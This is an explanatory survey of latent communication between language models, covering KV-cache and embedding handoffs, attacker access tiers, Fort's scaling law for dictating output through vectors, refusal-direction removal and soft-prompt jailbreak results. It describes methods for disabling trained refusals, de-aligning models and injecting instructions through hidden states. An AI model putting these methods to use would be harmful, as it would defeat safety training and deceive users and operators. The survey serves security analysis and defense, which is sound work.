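# Reading another model's hidden states: how much control the sender gains, and how receivers can be protected

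## What it means for one model to read another's hidden states

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many products now run several such models together, with one planning, another searching the web or reading documents, and a third writing the answer. The models usually pass results to each other as text. Since about 2023, researchers have also built systems that skip the text. One model, the sender, passes on some of the numbers it computed while reading, and a second model, the receiver, continues from them. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen representative works of this kind and calls the practice latent communication.

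The main reason for one model to read another's hidden states is to save computation. With text, the sender has to write its message piece by piece and the receiver has to process every piece again, which Liu estimates takes roughly twice the computation of writing the message alone. Text also omits information the sender computed, such as the alternatives and their probabilities. But reading hidden states creates a security problem, because the receiver acts on numbers that it did not compute and that a person cannot read. Whoever supplies those numbers may gain control over what the receiver does. The amount of control depends on which numbers are sent and where they enter the receiver's computation.

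### Tokens, embeddings, layers and activations

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Several of the attack studies use Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. Its tokenizer has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model looks up each token in a learned table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, each embedding has 2,560 numbers.

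The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced this design and named it the transformer. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, then a small network transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds the result of each step to the vector that entered that step, so the vector changes but keeps the same number of entries. The vector for one token position at one of these inner layers is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the last position's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

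"Hidden state" is the general term for everything the model computes between input and output: embeddings, activations, and the stored keys and values described below. Papers use the term differently. Liu, for example, reserves "hidden state" for the output of a complete layer and uses "activation" for any intermediate result.

### Attention and the KV cache

In the attention step the layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys of the positions before it (and its own), turns the comparisons into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as

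$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one.

In a simple example, every vector has a single number, so the square root is 1. The current query is 1, and three earlier tokens have the keys 2, 1 and 0 and the values 10, 0 and −10. The scores are then 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is about 5.8. If somebody can overwrite what the model has stored for the third token, raising its key from 0 to 5 increases its weight to 0.94 and lowers the output to −8.9. Keeping the key at 0 and changing the value from −10 to −100 gives an output of −2.4. An entry's key determines how much weight its value gets in the output,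 and the formula includes no check that either number is genuine.

Real models run many such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Qwen3-4B has 32 query heads per layer, which share eight sets of keys and values.

Because a position attends only backwards, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two phases of generation with this cache. In the first, now usually called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache and produces the first new token. In the second, decoding, it takes one token at a time, attends to the cache and adds that token's keys and values. The paper also notes that a token's cache entry depends on all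 the tokens before it, so the same word has different entries in different places.

After prefill, the model never goes back to the prompt. This matters for security because if somebody changed the cache and left the prompt as it was, the model would continue from the changed cache.

### What each kind of handoff replaces

The simplest handoff replaces the receiver's input vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* explains that, in the company's serving software, the supplied vectors bypass the tokenizer and the embedding layer and go straight into the transformer. vLLM, the open-source serving engine that Kwon and colleagues built, has the same option. Its *Prompt Embedding Inputs* page says that the model can process vectors that correspond to no token in its vocabulary, and that a caller may put them into any chat message, including the system message. The receiver still runs all its layers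 over these vectors, so it interprets the input itself, though that input may have no written form. The page warns, "Only enable this flag for trusted users!", but the stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the engine. It does not discuss what well-formed vectors could make the model do.

A sender can also reach further in and change an activation. The receiver computes its lower layers as usual, and at one layer the system replaces the activation or adds something to it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, write the additive version as

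$$a_\ell(x) \leftarrow a_\ell(x) + \alpha u_\ell$$

where a is the activation at layer ℓ for the input x, u is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. The lower layers have already done their work and cannot respond to the change. The layers above take it as given and compute that position's keys and values from it, which is how a change at one position spreads to every token the receiver writes afterwards.

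Handing over the KV cache goes furthest, because it supplies keys and values for every layer at once. Some methods put the sender's entries before the receiver's own, as if they were the start of its prompt. Others overwrite part of the receiver's cache. In the systems that *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies, the receiver reads almost none of the text itself. The sender prefills the system instructions, the user's request and nearly all of the fixed text that opens the answer. The receiver processes only the last token of that opening, then begins to write. In native inference, the baseline for comparison, the receiver reads all of this text itself.

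A model can normally use only a cache that it made itself. If the sender and receiver are different models, a function called a mapper has to translate the sender's cache. Engineers fit the mapper in advance by running both models on the same texts and making the translated cache resemble the receiver's own as closely as possible. Liu warns that even caches with identical dimensions can encode incompatible features.

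### How large the channels are

The size of each channel follows from Qwen3-4B's configuration file on Hugging Face. The file lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 2,560 numbers, 36 layers, eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and 16 bits per number. One position of KV cache therefore holds 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers, where the 2 accounts for the key and the value.

| Supplied for one token position | Numbers | Raw size in bits | Relative to one token |
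|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | one choice among 151,936 | 17.2 | 1 |
| Embedding | 2,560 | 40,960 | about 2,400 |
| Activation at one layer | 2,560 | 40,960 | about 2,400 |
| KV cache, all layers | 73,728 | 1,179,648 (144 KiB) | about 68,500 |

Qwen3-4B's cache is relatively small, at 144 KiB per token, because its query heads share keys and values. Kwon and colleagues calculated 800 KB per token for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. Even with Qwen3-4B, the totals grow quickly. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) ran a team of Qwen3-4B agents that passed on their full caches, and measured about 279 MB per question. That is a little under 2,000 token positions, which would take about 4 KB as token identities.

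Raw size is an upper limit, and some published comparisons treat it too casually. Liu sets 15 to 17 bits for a token against "over 40,000" for a hidden state, from which it would be easy to conclude that the receiver gets thousands of times more information. Liu also cautions that a larger payload can carry more state and still make the receiver worse. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) has a more careful formula. For n text tokens and m vectors the capacities are

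$$C_{\text{text}}(n)=n\log_2|\mathcal{V}|,\qquad C_{\text{latent}}(m)=m\,d_{\text{eff}}\log_2 B$$

where |V| is the vocabulary size, d_eff counts the coordinates that are effective and B is the number of values the model can tell apart in each. The formula assumes that every combination of values is possible. Vectors win, position for position, when d_eff log₂ B exceeds log₂ |V|. For Qwen3-4B that is a very low bar: eighteen effective coordinates out of 2,560, each with just two distinguishable values, would clear it. So the advantage of vectors over tokens is fairly safe to assume, while its size is something only experiments can settle.

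*StateBridge* (2026) examines the same gap by looking at what is lost in text. When a sender turns its hidden states into tokens, many different states produce the same token sequence, so the receiver can't tell them apart. With a vocabulary of about 150,000, a 64-token message carries at most 1,101 bits. The paper treats this as lost information, but the loss also helps protect the receiver, because a manipulation that leaves the sender's tokens unchanged never reaches it. If the sender passes its cache instead, nothing removes the manipulation, and 64 positions in a Qwen3-4B cache hold about 75 million bits.

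When the receiver prefills n tokens itself, its cache can take at most |V|ⁿ forms, one for each possible text, where |V| is the vocabulary size. A sender who writes the cache directly isn't limited to those forms. Nearly all the patterns the sender could write correspond to no text, but developers train and test a model's refusals on text.

### Four levels of access

How an attacker can use these channels depends on which part of the system they can access. Brito and Baquero distinguish three tiers of access, and Baser and colleagues study another between the first two.

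The weakest attacker only supplies text that some model in the system will read. The attacker could be a user, the author of a web page, email or shared document, or an agent in a team that lies in its ordinary messages. Such an attacker never sees a hidden state, but a handoff can still matter to them because it may change which model reads their text.

An attacker who chooses or replaces the sender decides which model computes the hidden state. Baser and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. A developer may unknowingly download a tampered model from a public repository, prefill may run on a machine outside the developer's control, or the sender may be an agent that belongs to another company. A mapper accepts the cache of any model with the right architecture, so a substitute works without further changes. The substitute might be a de-aligned model, which is a copy with its trained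 refusals removed. An attacker who runs the sender could also send any numbers they liked. Baser and colleagues restrict their attacker to running a public de-aligned model, so they describe their results as a lower bound.

An attacker with **write access** can set or change the numbers before the receiver uses them. Wang and colleagues list compromised inference infrastructure, debugging tools that expose intermediate states, cache middleware and third-party handoff components as possible sources of this access. Ordinary cache storage is another. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM now moves caches to host memory, shared file systems, object stores and other machines, and loads them back when a prompt recurs. The system files each piece under a key that depends on the token sequence, so a matching key shows that the tokens are the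 same but not that the stored numbers are the ones the model computed. Operators can also plug in their own storage modules, which write directly into the memory from which vLLM reloads caches. In an announcement with the cloud company Novita AI, vLLM (2026) presented an external service that owns the cache pool separately from the model process.

An outsider would first need access to the network between the machines. vLLM's *Security* describes traffic between machines, including cache transfers, as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. If that isolation fails, the caches can be exposed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* records a flaw in one of vLLM's cache-transfer components that allowed unauthorized access to KV caches over the network. Red Hat rated the flaw moderate because its own products isolate these machines by default.

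The strongest attacker has gradient access, which requires both write access and the receiver's weights. With these, they can calculate how a small change in each number in the vector would shift the receiver's output, then adjust all the numbers together to move it towards the output they want. An insider at the company that runs the model could have this access, and so could an intruder who reaches the serving machines. If the model's weights are public, the attacker needs only write access. This method works better on vectors than on text because the numbers in a vector can be changed in tiny steps along the gradient, whereas tokens are separate choices, so an attacker optimising text has to try out substitutions.

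The levels do not always build on one another. The strongest attacker in Baser and colleagues' study knows the weights of the sender, the mapper and the receiver, so it can compute gradients, but it can submit only text. Results for this attacker are therefore weak evidence of what it could do with write access to the cache.

### Four kinds of control

"Control" also covers very different achievements, and a high success rate at one of them is poor evidence for another.

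The least demanding goal is spoiling the answer, where the attacker wants the receiver to fail at a task it would otherwise get right, and any wrong answer will do. Wang and colleagues give their attacker this goal and measure the drop in accuracy. Since random damage to a hidden state can also ruin an answer, they compare their attack with changes in random directions and check that the output is still a valid attempt at the task. Without these checks, a drop in accuracy would show that the channel is fragile, but not whether an attacker can use it to steer the receiver.

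An attacker may instead want to shift a disposition, a general tendency in how the receiver responds. Researchers most often study refusal, where the attacker tries to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise decline. The attacker influences whether the model answers, but doesn't choose the words. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the receiver does what the attacker wanted. This rate needs a baseline, because receivers also comply with some harmful requests in native inference. Baser and colleagues therefore report the difference between the attack success rate and the native compliance rate.

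Planting an instruction is more specific. The receiver carries out the attacker's task while its user believes it is doing the user's task. In the familiar form, indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instruction in a web page or an email that the model reads for the user. With a handoff, another model may also encode the page for the receiver, or an attacker may put the equivalent of an instruction into the hidden state without any text.

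The most demanding kind of control is dictating the exact output, token for token. A receiver that always picks its most probable next token gives one fixed output for each input, so an attacker who supplies n tokens can obtain at most |V|ⁿ different outputs. To be able to force every possible 100-token text, they need at least 100 input tokens. A single Qwen3-4B embedding, however, has enough raw bits for about 2,400 tokens. Between 2021 and 2023, experiments with optimised input vectors began to test whether a model can be driven anywhere near that figure.

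### What a text message allows

Text between models is not safe, because it can carry injected instructions and filters miss some of them. But it still allows two defenses. A person or a program can read the message before it arrives, and block it, shorten it or keep it for a later investigation. The receiver also encodes the message itself, using weights its developers trained to refuse harmful requests and, in some models, to ignore instructions in data.

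Handing over the KV cache removes both. Baser and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant. A user asks it to fix a bug, and the bug report links to a web page. The main model has been safety-tested and specially trained to resist injected instructions, but it delegates the reading to a cheaper model. If the cheaper model replied with a summary, the main model would read the summary itself. When the cheaper model returns its cache instead, the main model writes the patch without encoding any of the page's text. Its training against injections concerns how it encodes untrusted text, so that training doesn't apply here.

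Sending a readable message along with the cache doesn't restore the first opportunity. In Brito and Baquero's system, each agent also issues a short written statement. A verifier can reject an agent based on that statement but cannot inspect the meaning of the cache. An attacker with write access can leave the statement plausible and change only the numbers in the cache, and the model that writes the final answer uses those numbers.

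## 2021 to 2023: Soft prompts, and how much output one controlled vector can dictate

### Training vectors instead of weights

The technique behind most attacks on hidden states began as a way to save storage. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by changing its weights, so the developer must store a full copy of the model for every task. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) kept the weights fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors, called the prefix, placed before the input. In GPT-2 these vectors are keys and values at every layer, so a prefix amounts to a few positions of KV cache that are trained rather than computed from text.

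For turning restaurant data into sentences, the prefix had about 250,000 numbers, while GPT-2 had 345 million weights. GPT-2 scored 69.7 with the prefix on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references, compared with 68.2 after full fine-tuning. With another model, BART, the prefix did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarizing news articles. Still, a model that had only processed text responded reliably to vectors that correspond to no text. Developers applied this to useful tasks, but the same training can target any output someone can specify.

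Li and Liang also trained vectors only at the input, now called soft prompts. The best scored 62.2, so access to GPT-2's cache gave clearly more control than access to its input. The difference may matter less in large models. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) found that soft prompts matched full fine-tuning once models had billions of parameters.

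### What a prefix can and cannot change

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) designed a small transformer in which one input vector can produce any text of N tokens. The vector works as a lookup table, with one number for each output position, and the model reads the entries in turn. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the vector can select any of Vᴺ texts, whereas a single ordinary token can select at most V. The proof relies on weights chosen for this purpose. On LLaMA-7B, a real model, trying all 32,000 tokens gave 24,426 different completions, and a partial search over vectors found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens. This confirms that a vector can produce more outputs than a single token can, but because the search was partial, it reveals little about the maximum.

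In an existing model, the attention formula restricts what a prefix can do. Let A_ij be the weight that position i gives to position j of the remaining text, and t_i the layer's output at position i, both without a prefix. If a single prefix vector s then takes a share α_i of the attention, the new values are

$$A'_{ij}=(1-\alpha_i)A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=\alpha_i W_V s+(1-\alpha_i)t_i$$

where W_V is the matrix that turns a vector into a value. The prefix scales all the other weights down by the same factor and pulls the output towards a fixed vector.

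In the earlier one-number example, three tokens had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output was 5.8. Adding a prefix entry with key 3 and value −50 takes 0.64 of the attention. The other weights fall to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the output becomes about −30. The prefix now has far more effect on the output than the text does, but it cannot make this layer give the third token more weight than the first.

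Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in small models. A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order got 91% of sequences right. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning achieved 0%. A second model had learned four tasks and performed one at random, but a prefix could make it perform any chosen task with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, but it could not teach the model to count repeated digits. A prefix can bring out or combine what a model has learned, but it seems unable to add an entirely new skill. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also concluded from a Bayesian analysis that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing weights.

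These limits offer a receiver little protection. An attacker rarely needs to teach a large model a new skill, because the model has usually already learned to write whatever the attacker wants. Petrov and colleagues suggested that alignment training masks undesirable skills without removing them, citing successful adversarial prompts as evidence. The attention limit also holds only within one layer, since the altered output can change what the next layer attends to. It covers only entries added in front of the text, so an attacker who can overwrite the text's own cache entries can change their keys and therefore the relative attention weights.

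Later theory has not settled how much a prefix can do in a real model. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a proof that prefixes can make even a single attention head approximate any continuous function, but cautions that the proof does not show that training could find such prefixes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) adds that earlier proofs of this kind rely on particular model weights, which ordinary training may never produce.

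### A scaling law for dictated output

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (December 2023), Fort measured how many output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling a given number of vectors. The study covered eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, five of them from Pythia, a family of research models with public weights.

Each experiment started with a random context and a random target text. The model's embedding layer turned the context into vectors, and the attacker could add anything to the first *a* vectors. Fort adjusted these additions using gradients computed through the rest of the model, until the model produced the target or the search ran out of steps. The model always chose its most probable next token. It could not guess the random target tokens from its knowledge of language, so the control had to come from the vectors.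 Fort calls these vectors activations, but in all the detailed experiments they came directly after the embedding layer, so "embeddings" is the more precise term.

The results fit a simple formula:

$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

Here t_max is the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and a is the number of positions the attacker controls. The fraction f is the share of numbers in each vector that the attacker may change, and n is the number of contexts that the same change has to work on, each with its own target. The constant κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate with one fully controlled vector. On Pythia-1.4B, twelve combinations of a, f and n fell close to a single line. Limiting the attacker to half of each vector reduced t_max by as much as requiring the same change to work on two contexts.

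The paper is unclear about what "success" means in these curves. Its text counts an attack as successful only if the model outputs the entire target, but one plot's caption describes the measured quantity as the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the caption is right, t_max is the length at which half the tokens are correct, which is weaker control.

Fort explains κ by counting bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each gives the attacker dp bits. Each output token is a choice among V possibilities and takes log₂ V bits to specify. If the attacker needs χ input bits for every output bit, then

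$$\kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2 V}$$

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. The smallest Pythia model has d = 512 and 16-bit numbers, so one vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token takes 15.6 bits. If every input bit controlled one output bit, the vector could dictate 8,192 / 15.6 ≈ 525 tokens. With the measured χ of about 22, it can dictate about 24. (The paper prints the number of possible vectors as 2²⁰⁴⁸. It should be 2⁸¹⁹², but the slip does not affect the other results.)

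Fort computed χ from the measured κ, so this calculation is not an independent prediction. The test is whether χ stays the same from model to model.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector, d | Dictated tokens per vector, κ | Input bits per output bit, χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
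| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Across all eight models, χ varies by a factor of more than three. The paper's abstract describes it as "remarkably constant" at about 16 to 25, but that range fits only the Pythia models. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and vector length, yet one vector dictates almost twice as many tokens in Phi-1.5, so training must matter too. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but allows less control. The formula's estimate for a new model is therefore accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

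A high χ also does not mean that a model resists attack in practice. The calculation counts all 16 bits of each number, and Fort notes that models may not use them all. Pythia-70M has a χ of 21.7, yet an attacker who controls a single vector can still make it output two dozen arbitrary tokens.

### Distance, and the comparison with text

In most of these experiments, the attacker controlled the whole context. Fort also tested the effect of placing random tokens between the controlled vector and the output. On Pythia-70M, up to about 100 intervening tokens made no visible difference, but beyond that, control declined with the logarithm of the distance. At 2,000 tokens, the attacker could still dictate about eight tokens with one vector, a third of the original number. An attacker who controls one early position in a long context can therefore retain considerable influence, at least in this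 small model.

For comparison, Fort attacked the same model by replacing tokens. The search took the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, tried every vocabulary entry in each position and kept the best. It took about 12 replaced tokens to force one chosen output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. Fort puts the average at 0.12 output tokens per input token, so one controlled vector could force about 200 times as many output tokens as one controlled token.

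Most of that difference comes from the number of bits available. Per bit, the token attack was more efficient, with a χ of 8.3 against 21.7 for vectors. The paper's introduction puts the two within a factor of two, but these figures differ by a factor of 2.6. The averaging seems to have given the least precise measurement the most weight, which would explain the discrepancy. The usual method, which gives more weight to more precise measurements, yields 0.093 output tokens per input token and a factor of 2.0.

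Either way, the comparison is approximate, because the token search never went back to revise an earlier choice. A better search might need fewer tokens, which would widen the gap per bit and narrow the gap per position. But no search could close the gap per position, because under greedy decoding n input tokens cannot force every possible text longer than n tokens. Fort concludes that turning input into tokens is a powerful defense, because it leaves the attacker so few bits to control.

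### What the experiments leave open

The models were small and had no safety training. The attacker had gradient access and could change the vectors by any amount. A check for unusually large vectors might have caught some of these changes, but Fort left limits on their size to future work.

The law also assumes that the receiver always picks its most probable token, but many systems sample from the probabilities instead. If a vector makes each of 100 target tokens 99% likely, a sampling receiver produces the whole text only 37% of the time.

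Finally, the law describes vectors at the model's input. Fort reports that attacks at later layers worked equally well, but gives no figures, and did not test KV caches. χ could be very different for a cache, where keys and values are spread over 36 layers in Qwen3-4B. If χ were 20, the formula would predict that one position of that model's cache can dictate more than 3,000 tokens, but there is no evidence for that number.

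### Later measurements, 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Fort's experiment on a current model. The closest evidence comes from compression research on how long a text an unmodified model can reproduce from one trained vector. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reported perfect reproduction with GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the maximum length.

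With Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues could store up to 1,568 tokens of a book in one vector, or 792 tokens of random dictionary words, with 99% of tokens correct. For random words, the maximum was 65 tokens with Pythia-160M, 72 with Pythia-410M and 139 with Pythia-1.4B, compared with Fort's 36, 70 and 128. These results agree fairly well, given that the studies used different targets and success criteria. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts.

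Whether newer models have a lower χ depends on how one counts. If each of the 792 random-word tokens counts as a free choice from Llama's vocabulary, χ is about 5. But tokenizers split many words into several tokens, and the later pieces are easier to predict, so this count overstates the vector's control. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the random words the vector removed. A 65,536-bit vector removed 4,541 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, and a 32,768-bit vector removed 2,265 for Llama-3.2-1B. Dividing the vector's size by the bits removed gives about 14 for both models. The same calculation gives 25 to 30 for these three Pythia models, so the Llama models seem to allow about twice as much control per input bit.

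The book passage could be twice as long as the random words because the model can partly predict ordinary prose, so the vector has to supply fewer bits per token. An attacker who wants fluent text can therefore dictate more of it than experiments with random tokens suggest.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the 99% criterion. Researchers had measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, and when the model had to continue from its own output, an early mistake ruined the rest. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 0.4%.

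Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target text one token at a time and counted only perfect reproduction in free generation. On average, one vector could still make Qwen3-4B reproduce 512 tokens of book text, Qwen3-8B 774 and Llama-3.1-8B 1,438. The figure for Qwen3-4B is about a fifth of what the embedding's raw size would allow. A different search method raised the result for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 tokens to 957, so all these figures, including Fort's, are best read as lower bounds. Capacity also depends on the model's depth, which Fort's formula does not include. When the researchers kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, capacity fell to 119 tokens.

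These methods need a separate optimization for each text, which limits an attacker who has to respond quickly. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) suggests that a model could learn to produce such vectors directly, because the vectors that work for a given text form connected regions. Tarasov and colleagues tried to reuse part of the solution across texts. They found a set of directions that worked for 50 texts together, but vectors for new texts using the same directions could store only about nine tokens.

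Most research on safety-trained models has not measured how many tokens an attacker can dictate. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) varies the share of each embedding that an attacker controls in Gemma 2, a quantity much like Fort's f, but records whether the model complies with harmful requests.

Vectors optimized to dictate a text also make the receiver worse at other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and left the original text in place. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. An attacker who wants to change one behavior and leave the rest intact would need a different kind of vector.

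## 2023 to 2025: Steering vectors and embedding attacks against safety training

A steering vector changes one general tendency in a model and leaves most of its other abilities intact. Instead of retraining a model, developers add such vectors to its activations to make it more truthful, for example, or more likely to answer in a certain format. The same technique can switch off trained refusals, which is a risk for a model that receives hidden states. By 2024, researchers had switched off refusals both by changing activations and by adding optimized vectors to the input.

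### How researchers obtain and apply a steering vector

The most common method uses pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the same question followed by a flattering or a neutral answer. The researcher runs the model on both texts, records the activation a at one layer ℓ and token position, and averages the differences over N pairs:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_\ell(x_i^+)-a_\ell(x_i^-)\right],\qquad u_\ell=\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

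Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each text, and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a unit vector u. To steer the model, the researcher adds αu to the activation at that layer while the model runs. A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 5), with an average of (5, 5). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is u = (0.6, 0.8). Adding −5u to a harmful request at (5, 5) moves it to (2, 1), the harmless average. Adding 5u to the harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 6), near the harmful ones. If refusal in the later layers depends on the activation's component along u, the model now answers the harmful request and refuses the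 harmless one.

A second method uses the principal component, the axis along which a set of activations varies most. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) paired harmless instructions with the opening words of a refusal and of a willing answer, then extracted this axis. An axis can be followed either way, so the researchers had to choose the direction that increased compliance. A third method learns the direction, either by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations or by optimizing a vector until it produces the wanted output.

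These methods can find quite different directions. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions from two kinds of classifier had similarities of 0.86 and 0.80 to the mean difference, but the principal component's similarity to it was only 0.29.

### The refusal direction

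Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the mean-difference method to refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate test prompts.

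They then intervened in both ways. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation whatever part of it lay along u:

$$a\leftarrow a-(u^\top a)\,u$$

In the toy example, the harmful request at (5, 5) has a component of 7 along u, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). When the researchers removed this direction from the models, they no longer refused harmful instructions. When the researchers added it, the models refused even harmless ones. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction causes refusals rather than merely accompanying them. Removing it also did little damage to the models' other abilities.

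Someone who holds the weights can make the removal permanent by editing every matrix that writes into the activations so that none can write along u. This takes little compute and produces a de-aligned model. The method still works on more recent models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same addition and removal to check the refusal directions it had extracted.

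Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model may recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for eleven sets of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering with them produced much the same trade-off between too much and too little refusal. An attacker can therefore use any of several directions, and a defender who guards only one leaves the others open.

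### Attacks through the input embeddings

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked refusals through the model's input. They froze the weights of four open models with 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and the safety classifier Llama Guard). They left the harmful request unchanged, added one or more vectors after it, and optimized those vectors until the model began its answer by agreeing to help. The vectors could take any value, with no limit on their size.

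The attack targets only the opening of the response, and the model generates the harmful content itself. This is often enough, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Xiong and colleagues measured how steering changed each next-token distribution in two models. They found the largest shift in the first few tokens, where the model usually starts either to refuse or to help.

Schwinn and colleagues tested an individual attack, with new vectors for each request, and a universal attack, with one set of vectors for all requests. Their main measure is the cumulative success rate, which counts an attack on a request as successful if at least one answer collected during optimization contains no refusal phrase. By this measure, the individual attack succeeded on 100% of requests for nearly every model and setting, and the lowest rate was 99.4%.

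Cumulative success can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, twenty attempts would break 88% of requests at least once. The researchers also measured success using only the answer at the first step where the model produced the agreeing opening. On Llama 2, this success rate was 68.5%, compared with 100% cumulatively. For universal attacks, they tested only the final vectors, and success on Vicuna ranged from 71.2% to 87.1%, falling as the number of vectors grew.

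Cumulative success is a good measure for a user attacking a model on their own computer, because that user can read every answer and keep the worst. In a handoff, a malicious sender may get only one attempt and never see the answer. If the receiver's weights are public, however, the sender can test vectors on a private copy and send only one that worked there. These tests will be less reliable if the sender doesn't know the rest of the receiver's context.

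Universal vectors also worked on requests that weren't used to optimize them. With half of the requests used for optimization and half for testing, cumulative success was close to 100% for all four models. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the receiver's next request. Vectors from the end of the optimization did worse than earlier ones, which suggests that they had become too specialized.

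Schwinn and colleagues used Llama 2 to compare embedding attacks with fine-tuning. They optimized a universal attack on 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three quarters of the dataset, where it succeeded 93.6% of the time. A copy of the model fine-tuned on examples of harmful conversations reached 88.8%. The fine-tuning run was short, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that embeddings give more control than changing the weights. The more important result is that the embedding attack used less memory and needed no examples of harmful text.

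Counting refusal phrases is a crude test, since a nonsense answer would also pass. But the attacked models wrote fluent text, and an automatic classifier rated the answers of three of the four models as significantly more toxic than before the attack. Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct.

A separate test supports the view from prefix-tuning research that training often hides what a model has learned without erasing it. Developers trained a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, and it then answered 3.6% of 55 questions about them. The embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%, although the attack had many attempts at each question and the original model had one.

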